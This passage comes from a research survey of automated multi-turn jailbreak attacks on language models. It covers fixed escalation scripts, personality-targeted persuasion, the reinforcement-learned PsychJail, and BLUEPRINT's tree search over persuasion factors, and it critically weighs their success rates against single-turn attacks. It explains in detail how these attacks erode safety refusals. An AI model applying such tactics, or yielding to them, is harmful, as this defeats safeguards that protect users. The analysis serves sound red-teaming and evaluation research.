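Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, instead fixed the whole conversation in advance. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive views. Each scenario fills in one of two templates with a topic and, for the illegal activities, a suitable occupation for the user. The target receives the same five messages in the same order even if it refuses or gives an unusually helpful answer.

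The only adaptation took place before the experiment, when Kumarappan and Mujoo tried many versions of the templates and kept those that worked best. In these trials, more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals. This is some evidence against a simple commitment theory, under which a model should become more willing as it keeps discussing the topic. The result fits better with Crescendo, which tends to leave the topic unnamed.

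The two templates also differ in how closely they follow the foot-in-the-door technique. The template for illegal activities moves from general questions to more sensitive ones. In the template for offensive views, the middle messages ask for no more than the first, and nearly all of the escalation comes in the final message. Both count as foot-in-the-door attacks in the paper, but the second is closer to a short chat followed by a large request.

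As with Wang's use of fiction, there is a confound, because the final message in each template gives an excuse for asking, such as a professional reason. An attack might succeed more because of this excuse than because of the four messages before it. Kumarappan and Mujoo partly deal with this by also sending the final message without any history. The excuse is present both times, so it can't by itself explain a difference between the two results. But in the illegal-activity template, the fourth message already gives the same excuse, so the history repeats the excuse as well as adding the earlier steps.

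| Attack | Fixed before the conversation | What depends on the replies | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The forbidden question and the method of splitting it | Which requests to split | Splits the refused request |
| Weng and colleagues | A graded series of requests | Whether to add a step or ask for a revised answer | Deletes the request, then adds a smaller step or has the last answer revised |
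| Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues | General instructions, examples and limits on length | Every question after the first | Deletes the question and writes another |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | All five messages | Nothing | Sends the next message anyway |

A fixed script makes models easier to compare because every target gets the same messages. If one model complies and another doesn't, the difference can't come from the attacker writing better questions for the first. Crescendo produces a different conversation for each target, which makes such comparisons harder. However, a model that resists a fixed script may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in almost none of the scenarios, but a real attacker would read its refusals and try something else.

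## How do attacks choose a persuasion tactic at each turn?

An attacker who uses persuasion tactics has to decide how far the next request should go, as in any gradual escalation, and also what reason to give for it, such as evidence, authority or an emergency. The earliest attack of this kind tried one tactic after another. Later attacks use a personality test to pick a tactic, train a model to choose one after each reply, or search for good combinations by trial and error.

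### A list made for single messages

Much of this work starts from a list of 40 persuasion techniques in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The list draws on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Each entry has a name, a definition and an example of someone trying to get a smoker to quit. The techniques range from logical appeals and expert endorsements to threats and false promises. The paper classes 31 of them as ethical and 9 as unethical.

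A language model rewrote each forbidden request to use one named technique, and the target received the result as a single message. In the first experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried every technique on 42 requests, with 20 rewritten versions for each pairing, or 33,600 messages in total. No technique was best for every kind of request, so an attacker gains something by matching the technique to the request. For example, logical appeals worked better on requests for unlicensed legal practice than on requests about political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better on the campaigning requests.

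The second experiment tried the techniques one after another instead of choosing among them. If one failed, the attack opened a new conversation and tried the next, for up to ten passes through the list, or 400 conversations per request. A bookshop user might argue that spoilers make novels more enjoyable, then start a new chat as the novel's editor. These are single-turn attacks because each attempt starts a new conversation.

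Some techniques on the list, such as foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face, hardly fit into one message because they need a first request and a reply before the real request. A single message can mention an earlier favour, but the target won't have granted it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that people usually persuade over several turns and with a mix of techniques, but leave this for later research.

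### Matching one tactic to a personality

Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, criticize earlier persuasion attacks for using the same tactics on every model. They argue that models pick up human weaknesses from human text, and that training them to converse like humans makes these weaknesses worse. If models also differ in personality, different tactics should work on different models.

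Their attack, called Human-like Psychological Manipulation, begins with harmless questions, such as how the target would handle a conflict between two team members. A separate model rates the answers from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The attack then picks the trait whose average rating is furthest from the midpoint:

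d* = argmax_d |V_d − 3|,

where V_d is the average rating for trait d. A table made in advance lists how often each tactic succeeded against each kind of personality, and the attack takes the most successful tactic for that trait.

Suppose the bookshop's assistant scores 4.6 for agreeableness, 4.2 for conscientiousness, 3.4 for openness, 3.1 for extraversion and 1.9 for neuroticism. Agreeableness is furthest from 3, by 1.6 points. Liu and Lin list pressure from an authority or from peers as the best tactics against a highly agreeable model, so the user might claim to be the shop's manager.

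In the published algorithm, the attacker divides the chosen tactic into stages before sending the first message, and only the wording depends on the replies. An attacker who claims to be a manager, for example, would keep up that claim for the whole conversation. If the assistant asks for proof, she can respond to the objection, but she can't switch to an appeal to evidence.

The rule for choosing a tactic relies on the target's most extreme trait, which isn't necessarily the easiest to exploit. The table comes from GPT-4, which Liu and Lin instructed to play 11 personas. Applying it to another model assumes that a model with a high agreeableness score responds to pressure the way GPT-4 does when told to be agreeable. Removing the personality step lowered the success rate from 88% to about 53%, but Liu and Lin had again given the targets strong personas. An ordinary assistant may have no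 trait that stands out as much, so the step may help less.

It's also unclear whether the personality questions stay in the conversation. Liu and Lin describe them as part of one continuing exchange, but their algorithm starts the attack with an empty history. If they do stay, these harmless questions could work as small first requests, regardless of what the answers reveal about personality.

According to the formal account of the mechanism, a jailbreak happens when the persona and the tactic together make compliance more probable than refusal. This condition describes the outcome without explaining it, because compliance becomes more likely than refusal in most successful jailbreaks, with or without a persona.

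### Assessing the last reply before choosing

In PsychJail, the attack by Feng and colleagues, the attacking model chooses a new tactic at every turn. Its output at turn t has three parts, always in the same order:

a_t = (n_t, c_t, m_t),

where n_t is a written assessment of the target's last reply, c_t is the name of a tactic and m_t is the message, the only part that the target receives. Because a language model writes from left to right, the assessment can influence the choice of tactic, and both can influence the message. The tactics come from the list by Zeng and colleagues.

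The purpose of the assessment is to judge whether the target has recognised the last message as an attempt to persuade it. This idea comes from the Persuasion Knowledge Model. Feng and colleagues suppose that the target has a hidden state, z_t, which records the kinds of tactic it has recognised so far. Their central assumption is that, for any tactic c,

E[s_t | z_t = recognised, c_t = c] < E[s_t | z_t = not recognised, c_t = c],

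where s_t is the judge's score for the reply, from 0 to 1, and E is the expected value. A tactic has a lower expected score once the target has recognised that kind of tactic.

Suppose the bookshop user claims to be the novel's editor, and the assistant answers that people often make such claims to get spoilers. If the inequality holds, claiming to be the publisher should work less well than it would have on an unsuspecting assistant. The user would do better to try a different tactic, such as an appeal to evidence.

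Feng and colleagues assume this hidden state and do not observe it. The attacker has to guess it from the replies, and the researchers did not compare how the same tactic performs on targets that have recognised it and targets that have not, so the attack's success doesn't confirm the inequality. Even if repeated tactics did fail more often, recognition would be only one possible reason. An earlier refusal in the conversation might make further refusals more likely, or the request might be a hard one, which would also explain why the attacker is still working on it.

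The assumption also goes further than the psychology behind it supports, since people sometimes go along with a tactic they have recognised. Recognition might hardly matter for some tactics on the list, since a person who notices that someone is using evidence to persuade her may still find the evidence convincing.

Detecting a persuasion attempt can affect the target's later replies only while that attempt remains in the conversation history. PsychJail leaves failed messages there, whereas Crescendo and the attack by Weng and colleagues delete refused ones. An attacker who can delete these messages has less need to assess whether the target has detected the attack.

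Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker that outputs only messages can't keep track of what the target has recognised. This is true of an attacker with no memory, but one that rereads the whole conversation before each message has the same clues and could respond to them without writing anything down. The three-part output more clearly helps researchers, who can use it to check what the attacker was trying to do.

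The researchers had two language models from other developers check 2,000 of the trained attacker's turns, and in 85.7% of cases both agreed that the message used the tactic the attacker had named. When the researchers attached false names to 500 messages, both models accepted the false name only 1.9% of the time. Training seems to have made the names more accurate, especially in opening messages. The share of openings that matched their label rose from 52.6% in the example conversations from which the attacker first learned the format to 83.9% after reinforcement learning. The mismatches in the examples were often small talk labeled with a specific tactic.

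The assessments were not checked in this way. During training, the attacker had to write an assessment in the correct format at every turn, but the reward did not depend on whether the assessment was right.

### A reward for early success

The attacker learned its preferences through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. The main part of PsychJail's reward is

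ρ = max_t (s_t / t).

The training program divides the judge's score at each of the five turns by the turn number and uses the largest result as the attacker's reward. The attacker gets this reward only if its output was in the correct format at every turn.

| Judge's score for the reply | Reward at turn 1 | At turn 2 | At turn 3 | At turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
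| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The discount is so steep that a score of 0.5 at turn 1 earns more than a perfect score at turn 3. In the bookshop example, this training would favor getting a strong hint straight away over getting the culprit's name two turns later.

Feng and colleagues justify the discount on the grounds that real users have limited patience. With the discount, between 63% and 71% of requests succeeded at turn 1, depending on the target, and the average successful turn was between 1.20 and 1.37. They hadn't expected PsychJail to become a single-turn attack, because they thought a safety-trained target would refuse a blunt opening request and the attacker would have to keep going. Without the division by turn number, success came later.

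Most of PsychJail's successes come at turn 1, when the attacker has no reply to assess and the target has seen no earlier tactic that it could recognise. The theory of recognition therefore can't explain them. Under the definition used here, they are single-turn attacks by a model that has learned which of the 40 techniques to open with. Only the remaining successes could have come from reading a reply and changing tactics.

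The early successes also make the sequence of tactics hard to interpret. Training conversations continued for all five turns even if the target complied on the first, and the algorithm gave every turn the same credit. In a five-tactic sequence that looks like a planned persuasion strategy, the last four tactics may have come after the attack had already worked.

Training also narrowed the list of techniques. In the evaluation, the attacker used only 27 of the 40, and most successes came from a few of them. If we convert the paper's measure of variety into a number of equally common tactics, we get about two for the target with the least variety and three and a half for the one with the most. The 13 unused techniques may still be effective. Reinforcement learning favours whatever works early on, so the attacker may have dropped techniques that began badly before trying them enough to learn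 whether they work.

### Searching over combinations

BLUEPRINT, an attack by Chen and colleagues, lets the attacker combine several tactics in one message. It uses 18 factors in five families. Chen and colleagues credit a 2025 attack by Huang and colleagues with an earlier version of this approach. That attack used the elaboration likelihood model to expand the range of strategies.

| Family | Factors |
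|---|---|
| Task and capability | Self-efficacy, operational capability, clarity of the task, limited scope, plausible context |
| Legitimacy and norms | Authority, social proof, legitimacy, shared values, approval by norms |
| Relational | Affinity, warmth, reciprocity |
| Pressure | Urgency, commitment and consistency, loss, cognitive dissonance |
| Reward | Gain |

Some of these factors are hardly persuasion. A clear description, for example, makes a task easier to carry out regardless of the reader's psychology. If a clearer description raises the success rate, the target may have understood the request better rather than been persuaded.

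How tactics are grouped into families also depends partly on the researchers' judgment. Chen and colleagues count reciprocity as relational and commitment as a kind of pressure. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, puts both in one group with emotional appeals. Zeng and colleagues list reciprocity as a linguistic technique and put door-in-the-face under commitment, although Cialdini and colleagues explained that effect by reciprocity. A finding that "pressure" or "commitment" works on a model therefore depends on how the researchers grouped the tactics.

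With each factor either on or off, one message has 2^18, or 262,144, possible settings. Over four turns, the number of plans is

(2^18)^4 = 2^72 ≈ 4.7 × 10^21.

Order matters, so a plan that begins with authority and ends with urgency is different from one that does the reverse. The search also requires at least one active factor at each turn, which excludes only a tiny fraction of the plans.

Since BLUEPRINT can try at most 24 of these plans per request, it chooses them by Monte Carlo tree search. The plans form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of factors for the next turn. Each trial runs a conversation according to one plan, and a judge scores the final reply from 1 to 5. The program then picks the branch to explore next by comparing

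Q/N + c√(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the total score from trials on that branch, N is the number of those trials, N_parent is the number for the branch above it, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours those with few trials. The program changes some of the factors in a promising plan to make new ones, and stops when a reply scores 5.

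The plan fixes the factors before a trial conversation begins, so the target's replies affect the wording of later messages but not the planned factors. If the bookshop's assistant rejects an appeal to authority at turn 1, and the plan has another one at turn 2, the second appeal stays in the plan. The model that writes the message can drop a factor that doesn't suit the moment, so BLUEPRINT records both the planned factors and the ones the model used. A larger change of approach has to wait for the next trial.

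### A situation that continues between turns

A separate part of BLUEPRINT invents a context for the user's requests. It specifies the time, place and circumstances, who the user is, and how the target should see the exchange, for example as ordinary professional help. The user's identity and project stay the same throughout the conversation, while events and the relationship develop.

The bookshop user might be organising a reading group that meets on Thursday. At turn 1 she is choosing a book. By turn 3 she is preparing the discussion and has little time left, so an appeal to urgency fits the story.

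The program that generates the situation isn't given the factors the search has chosen. A third program combines the situation and the factors when it writes the message. Chen and colleagues separated them so that they could remove either the situation or a family of factors on its own. The parts of the situation are harder to separate from one another. When the researchers left out the instruction on how the target should interpret the exchange, that framing still appeared in 70% to 85% of the situations, depending on the turn.

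BLUEPRINT also stores situations and messages that scored well, and uses them as guidance for later requests. An attack on a request late in the test set can therefore benefit from trials on earlier requests as well as its own, which are limited to 24.

### What a search can reveal

BLUEPRINT records the factors and the judge's score at every turn, so researchers can see which combinations of factors tend to appear in successful conversations and which changes of tactic tend to follow a refusal. They can also disable a family of factors and repeat the search to see whether the success rate falls.

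The records are harder to interpret than results from a controlled experiment. The search repeatedly selects factors that scored well, and a conversation ends as soon as it succeeds, so the factors used at turns 3 and 4 appear mostly with difficult requests. On the three most resistant targets, successful conversations already scored 0.64 to 1.58 points higher than failures after the first turn, whichever family the attack had opened with. Some requests were probably easier. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their findings about individual factors as associations rather than evidence of cause.

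The judge also influences the records. DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the messages and scored the replies during the search, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another judge could have led the search to different plans.

### Fixed, learned and searched choices

| Attack | Options | When it chooses | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 techniques, one per message | Before each new conversation | Which techniques have already failed |
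| Liu and Lin | One tactic for the whole conversation | Once, before the attack begins | The target's personality ratings and a fixed table |
| Feng and colleagues | 40 techniques, one per turn | At every turn | The conversation so far and preferences learned in training |
| Chen and colleagues | Any combination of 18 factors at each turn | Before each trial conversation | The scores of earlier trials |

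A fixed choice is the easiest to inspect but the slowest to correct. If Liu and Lin's table is wrong about a target, the attack uses the wrong tactic until the conversation ends. A learned choice requires a lot of training in advance but little work afterwards. It may also work less well on models other than the one it was trained against. The version of PsychJail that trained against the easiest target did worst on the others. A searched choice needs no advance training and can find combinations of tactics that people might not think to test, but it requires trial conversations for every new request.

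Attacks that learn or search for tactics are better suited to breaking a model than to measuring which tactics work on it, because they soon stop using tactics that fail and so collect little evidence about them. The exhaustive first experiment by Zeng and colleagues instead used every technique in 60 messages per category of request, which was inefficient as an attack but makes the techniques easier to compare. However, those 60 messages came from only three requests, and all of them were single-turn.

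Feng and colleagues propose a multi-turn version of this comparison. The experimenter would stop conversations at similar points, choose the next tactic at random, and have a separate model write the message, so that the result wouldn't depend on which tactics the attacker had practised. The same method could help test the recognition inequality if some conversations already contained a failed attempt with the chosen tactic and others a failed attempt with a different one.

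## Do they succeed more often than single-turn attacks?

Each paper that introduces a psychological multi-turn attack reports that the attack succeeded more often than the best single-turn attack it was compared with, by 19 to 30 percentage points on average. These comparisons are seldom equal, because the attacks were allowed different numbers of attempts and sometimes had different amounts of training. Under more equal conditions, attackers trained on whole conversations still succeed much more often, but multi-turn attacks without such training often do no better than a good single-turn attack.

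| Paper | Test | Its own attack | Best single-turn attack | Other multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60 questions, 8 models | 83.9% | GPTFuzzer, 54.2% | None |
| Weng and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 100 requests, 7 models | 94% | ReNeLLM, 75% | 28% and 59% |
| Weng and colleagues, HarmBench | 80 requests, 7 models | 91% | ReNeLLM, 61% | 25% and 55% |
| Feng and colleagues | 543 requests, 4 models | 87.3% | ReNeLLM, 63.6% | 5.8% to 86.2% |
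| Chen and colleagues | 80 requests, 6 models | 79.2% | CL-GSO, 51.4% | 11.5% to 36.1% |

### What the original papers compared

Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 83.9% for their multi-turn attack, compared with 5% for asking the forbidden questions directly. A direct request isn't an attack, so that comparison mostly shows that the models had some safety training. They also tested two single-turn attacks, with 20 rounds of search each. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, averaged 40% over the eight models, and GPTFuzzer, which alters existing jailbreaks, averaged 54%.

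Claude 2 and Claude Instant account for nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap. Wang's attack succeeded 68% of the time on Claude 2 and 83% on Claude Instant, while neither rival ever succeeded on either model. On the other six models, Wang's attack averaged 87% and GPTFuzzer averaged 72%. The two attacks tied on one of those six models and differed by a single question on another.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, the number of turns didn't predict which attack would do better. The strongest rival to their own multi-turn attack was ReNeLLM, a single-turn attack that rewrites the forbidden request and nests it in an invented scenario. ReNeLLM beat the other two multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and Chain of Attack, on both sets of requests.

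Weng and colleagues also ran their attack with only its graded series of requests, leaving out the steps that follow a refusal, in which it adds an intermediate request or has the target revise an answer. On the four models for which they give figures, this reduced version averaged a 72.5% success rate on JailbreakBench, compared with 69.5% for ReNeLLM and about 95% for the full attack. Nearly all of the full attack's lead over ReNeLLM therefore depended on the steps that follow a refusal.

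The paper's table gives 88% and 84% for the full attack on GPT-4o, but its text gives 93% and 90%. The overall averages of 94% and 91% are consistent with the table's figures.

Feng and colleagues also found that ReNeLLM was the best single-turn attack, 24 points behind PsychJail. But PsychJail's opening message alone succeeded on about 66% of requests, averaged over the four targets. ReNeLLM succeeded on about 62% when every request counts equally, as in the 66% figure. PsychJail's opening messages were therefore only slightly better than ReNeLLM, and most of PsychJail's lead came from the four turns that followed.

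PsychJail had another advantage. Its average combines four attackers, and Feng and colleagues tested each one on the same model they had trained it against. The attacker trained against Mistral-7B averaged 57% on the other three models, slightly below ReNeLLM's 59%. The attacker trained against Gemma-2-9B did much better on the models it wasn't trained against, with 85% compared with ReNeLLM's 68%. The advantage over single-turn attacks therefore depends a good deal on which model the attacker was trained against.

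Chen and colleagues compared BLUEPRINT with eleven other attacks. The runner-up was CL-GSO, the earlier attack by Huang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues don't label CL-GSO as single-turn or multi-turn, but they present using several turns as their own extension of that work, so it belongs with the single-turn attacks.

The other multi-turn attacks in the comparison all scored below FlipAttack, a single-turn attack that averaged 39.8% with only two queries per request. X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise a conversation, averaged 36.1%, Crescendo 15.7%, and RACE 11.5%.

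On one target, GPT-OSS-120B, BLUEPRINT succeeded less often than two single-turn attacks. It succeeded on 42.5% of requests, compared with 52.5% for CodeAttack and 46.3% for Mousetrap. CodeAttack turns the request into a code-completion task, which has little to do with persuasion. With only 80 requests, the 95% confidence interval for BLUEPRINT runs from 32.3% to 53.4%, so the order of the three attacks is uncertain.

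An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), reported that human testers talking to models over several turns got past defences that had held up well against automated single-turn attacks. But the testers also brought skill and persistence, so the result doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed.

### How many tries did each attack get?

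Suppose the user in the bookshop can send the assistant twenty messages. She could use them to ask for the ending in twenty new conversations, or to hold four conversations of five turns each. But a researcher who compares one five-turn conversation with a single message gives the conversation four more chances to draw out the ending, apart from any effect of the earlier turns.

In PsychJail, an attacker that fails on its first message can still succeed on any of the next four. A fairer test of whether the conversation itself helps would let the same attacker send five opening messages, each in a new chat, and compare the result with five turns in one chat. If the separate openings succeeded as often, the later turns would have helped only as extra tries.

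The three attempts that Weng and colleagues allowed per request raise the same problem. They ran the rival attacks at their default settings, which have their own rules about retrying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any success counts, the chance of success in three attempts is

1 − (1 − p)³.

Setting this equal to 0.94 gives p = 1 − 0.06^(1/3), or about 0.61, so an attack that works 61% of the time would score 94% under this rule. For the 91% on HarmBench, the rate per attempt would be about 55%. Both rates are below ReNeLLM's scores on the same requests, but those scores may also include retries, so they can't be read as rates per attempt.

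The calculation assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, which is unlikely because some requests are harder than others. Imagine that the bookshop's assistant gives away half of its fifty endings 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A single attempt succeeds on 50% of the endings on average. If attempts were independent with a 50% chance each, three of them would succeed on 87.5% of the endings. The real figure would be

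½(1 − 0.1³) + ½(1 − 0.9³) ≈ 63.5%.

Most of the extra attempts are wasted because the easy endings usually come out on the first try, while the hard ones stay hidden after the third. After a failure, it is more likely that the user has picked a hard ending and will fail again.

Some requests are harder than others, so retries add less than the simple formula suggests. A score of 94% after three attempts therefore implies an average success rate of at least 61% per attempt. If every request either always succeeded or always failed, the rate per attempt would be 94% and retries would add nothing. The rate for Weng's attack lies between these two figures, unless the attack used earlier failures to improve later attempts, in which case its first attempts could have succeeded less than 61% of the time.

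In some tests, retries added nothing. Wang and colleagues gave PAIR and GPTFuzzer 20 rounds per question, and both attacks failed on all 60 questions with either Claude model. If each round had an independent 5% chance of success, an attack would be expected to succeed on about 64% of the questions. More rounds would probably not have helped those two attacks, so the advantage of Wang's attack on the Claude models is hard to attribute to the number of tries.

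The reported query counts can also be misleading, because BLUEPRINT's count leaves out its search. On GLM-4.7, Chen and colleagues list 3.7 queries per request for BLUEPRINT and 77.5 for CL-GSO. But BLUEPRINT's search tried about nine conversations per request on that model, each with up to four messages, so the total could be as high as 36. CL-GSO's count seems to include its whole search, since it is exactly 90 on GPT-5.1, where CL-GSO never succeeded. BLUEPRINT may well have used fewer queries, but perhaps half as many rather than a twentieth.

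Zhang and colleagues directly tested how much limiting an attacker's attempts matters. They ran five multi-turn attacks on four models, first with up to 50 interactions each and then with at most 10, no restarts and no more than three retries per turn. Under the tighter limits, Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 12 to 35 points, depending on the model. X-Teaming's fell by 16 to 31 points. ActorBreaker can switch to a new line of questioning when one fails, and its success rate fell by 20 to 36 points.

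The smaller budget only slightly reduced the scores of the two attacks most closely related to the foot-in-the-door technique, by at most 7.5 points for Weng's attack and 3.2 for Crescendo. The high score of Weng's attack therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from a large search, though the smaller budget still allowed it to retry a refused turn.

### Why the same attack scores differently in different papers

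A new attack looks better when the attacks it is compared with do badly, and results for those attacks vary widely between papers. Chain of Attack averaged 28% and 25% in tests by Weng and colleagues but 5.8% in tests by Feng and colleagues. On GPT-4o alone, Weng and colleagues got 3% and 1%, while Zhang and colleagues got 92.5% with the larger budget and the attack's own kind of judge. Weng and colleagues credit the attack to a different group than the other two papers do, so they may not have run the same version. Even without their figures, the results range from 5.8% to 92.5%.

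Different targets explain only some of this variation. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same attacks as Feng and colleagues on two of the same models. Both papers used requests from the standard part of HarmBench and HarmBench's classifier as the judge, but their results still differ by as much as 39 points.

| Attack | Target | Feng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
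|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (single-turn) | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3% | 46.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (single-turn) | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 29.6% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0% | 38.4% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 46.5% |

AutoDAN-Turbo works out its own strategies by trial and error and then uses them in single messages. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, beats it on both models in Feng and colleagues' results but loses to it on both in He and colleagues' results. The two comparisons therefore point to opposite conclusions about whether several turns help.

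Feng and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench and He and colleagues took 159, but that difference is too small to explain a fall from 85% to 46.5% by itself. The likelier causes are the settings for each attack, such as which model wrote the attacker's messages, how many plans it could try, and how high a score the judge had to give for a reply to count as a success. Feng and colleagues required a classifier score above 0.9, which should lower their results, yet most of them are higher.

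Researchers also choose which single-turn attacks to compare against. ReNeLLM was the best single-turn attack in both papers that tested it, but neither He and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included it. He and colleagues also left out CodeAttack, which came top on GPT-OSS-120B in Chen's tests. A multi-turn attack that beats every single-turn attack in a table might still lose to one the researchers left out.

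### Judges can favour one kind of attack

Using the same judge for every attack removes one source of unfairness, but the comparison is still unfair if the judge's mistakes help some attacks more than others.

Zhang and colleagues scored the same replies twice, first with the kind of judge that came with each attack, and then by counting a success only if three different judges agreed. On Llama-3-8B, the stricter rule lowered the success rate of Weng's attack from 93.1% to 25.2% and Crescendo's from 61.0% to 52.8%, which put Crescendo ahead. The drop for Weng's attack was 68 points, compared with only 4 points under the smaller budget on the same model.

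The lower figure may understate the attack's success, because requiring three judges to agree lets the strictest overrule the others and will reject some real successes. But Crescendo's figure fell far less under the same rule, so the replies that Weng's attack obtained must have been more open to dispute, perhaps because they were on the right topic but didn't contain what was originally requested.

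Zhang and colleagues tested no single-turn attacks, so their results don't show how ReNeLLM would have done under the same rule. Weng and colleagues did use one judge, GPT-4o, for all the attacks they compared. It assessed both how harmful a reply was and how well it matched the request. If it also scored on-topic replies too generously, the 94% and ReNeLLM's 75% could both be too high, possibly by different amounts.

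Wang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, on 96 conversations they had labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels 91% of the time and found 99% of the real successes, so nearly all of its mistakes were failures it counted as successes. They note that their attack tends to produce answers that mix harmless and harmful text, and that such answers are hard to judge.

More tries also give a judge more chances to mistake a failed reply for a success. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, independently each time. An attack that never works would then appear to succeed on 5% of requests with one try, 14% with three, and 71% with 24. Real errors are probably not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but an attack with more tries still gains from a lenient judge even when its messages are no better.

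The problem is worse when the judge also guides the attack. The classifier that scored PsychJail in the evaluation also supplied its reward during training. BLUEPRINT's search kept the conversations that its judge rated highest, and the same ratings then determined which ones counted as successes. Attacks developed this way may learn what earns a high score from the judge as well as what breaks the target. Most of the single-turn attacks they were compared with were not optimized against the judge that scored them.

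### A comparison on more equal terms

He and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They gave each attack one attempt per request, limited conversations to five turns by default, and scored all the results with the same classifier. They also report how many calls each attack made to the target model. Their own attack, TRACE, did better than other attacks that made about as many calls and some that made many more.

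The table below averages their results over three sets of requests, 414 in total.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (single-turn) | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn, untrained) | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% | 38.4% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn, untrained) | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| Crescendo (multi-turn, untrained) | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 28.7% |
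| TROJail (multi-turn, trained) | 78.8% | 61.4% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| TRACE (multi-turn, trained) | 89.6% | 87.4% | 84.3% | 87.1% |

On average, the best single-turn attack did slightly better than all four of the untrained multi-turn attacks that He and colleagues tested. In an untrained attack, the attacker is an ordinary language model following instructions, not one trained on the outcomes of earlier attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the single-turn attack beat each of the four by at least ten points. Only one of the four, Crescendo, resembles the psychological attacks.

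The order changes on gpt-oss-20b, where X-Teaming and ActorAttack both succeeded about 35% of the time and none of the three single-turn attacks got above 6% on any set of requests. This is the clearest sign in the paper that several turns can help without any training, but they weren't enough by themselves, since Crescendo succeeded only 8.5% of the time on the same model. A different single-turn attack might also have worked on gpt-oss-20b, because CodeAttack did well against the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

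The trained multi-turn attackers did much better than the other attacks. TRACE and TROJail are trained by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, and neither works from a list of persuasion tactics. TRACE also estimates how much each turn contributed to the outcome and adjusts that turn's reward accordingly. He et al. repeated their evaluation with two other judges, GPT-4o and a safety classifier called Llama Guard 4. TRACE still did better than the existing attacks under both, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to score well with the judge used in training.

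Part of the lead comes from training. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, succeeded 29.0% of the time when it used up to five turns without training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that to 72.4%. The number of turns was the same before and after training, so extra turns can't explain the improvement.

Training may help an attacker this much only when it has several turns. Jailbreak-R1, a single-turn attacker also trained by reinforcement learning, averaged only 25.8%, compared with TRACE's 87.1%. But the two attackers were trained with different procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns. Training one model twice in the same way, once for five-turn conversations and once for five separate messages, would isolate it.

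### The same message with and without a history

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a simpler test with their fixed scripts. For each of 1,500 scenarios, they sent the script's final message to seven models, once after the four earlier turns and once alone. Because the scripts are fixed, the attacker can't use the earlier turns to get more tries or write a better final message, so any difference between the two results has to come from the target reading those turns.

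The effect of the earlier turns depended heavily on the model. They raised the success rate by as much as 32 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost completely with or without them, and Claude 3 Haiku also resisted strongly but not perfectly.

This is good evidence that a conversation history can make some models more likely to grant a given request, but weaker evidence that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn attacks. Kumarappan and Mujoo wrote the final message to follow four others, and someone sending only one message would write it differently. In the bookshop example, the user might include the story about editing the novel in her single message instead of building it up over several turns.

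A second kind of test keeps the content the same and changes only whether it is sent in one turn or several. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that prompts with identical content could get different results in the two formats. Better protection against one format didn't guarantee better protection against the other. This is a reason to test both, but not to assume that multi-turn attacks are stronger. The dataset relied on ciphers to disguise requests, so its results may not carry over to persuasion or gradual escalation.

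In *M2S* (2025), Ha, Kim and colleagues merged attacks that people had already carried out over several turns into single messages, and some of the merged versions did better than the original conversations. Replay experiments by Wei and colleagues support a similar conclusion for short attacks. In both studies, some attacks worked without the target first answering the earlier messages, though the attackers may have needed those answers to write the attacks.

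The other way to make the comparison fairer is to give the single-turn attacker more attempts. Yang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) and concluded that automated multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn attacks, once they allowed for what the attacker learns from refusals. This conclusion fits He and colleagues' results for untrained attacks better than their results for trained ones. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo would need about 46 independent attempts to raise its success rate from 3.9% to the 84.3% that TRACE reached in one conversation, and more if some requests are harder than others.

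## Is it the psychology that makes them work?

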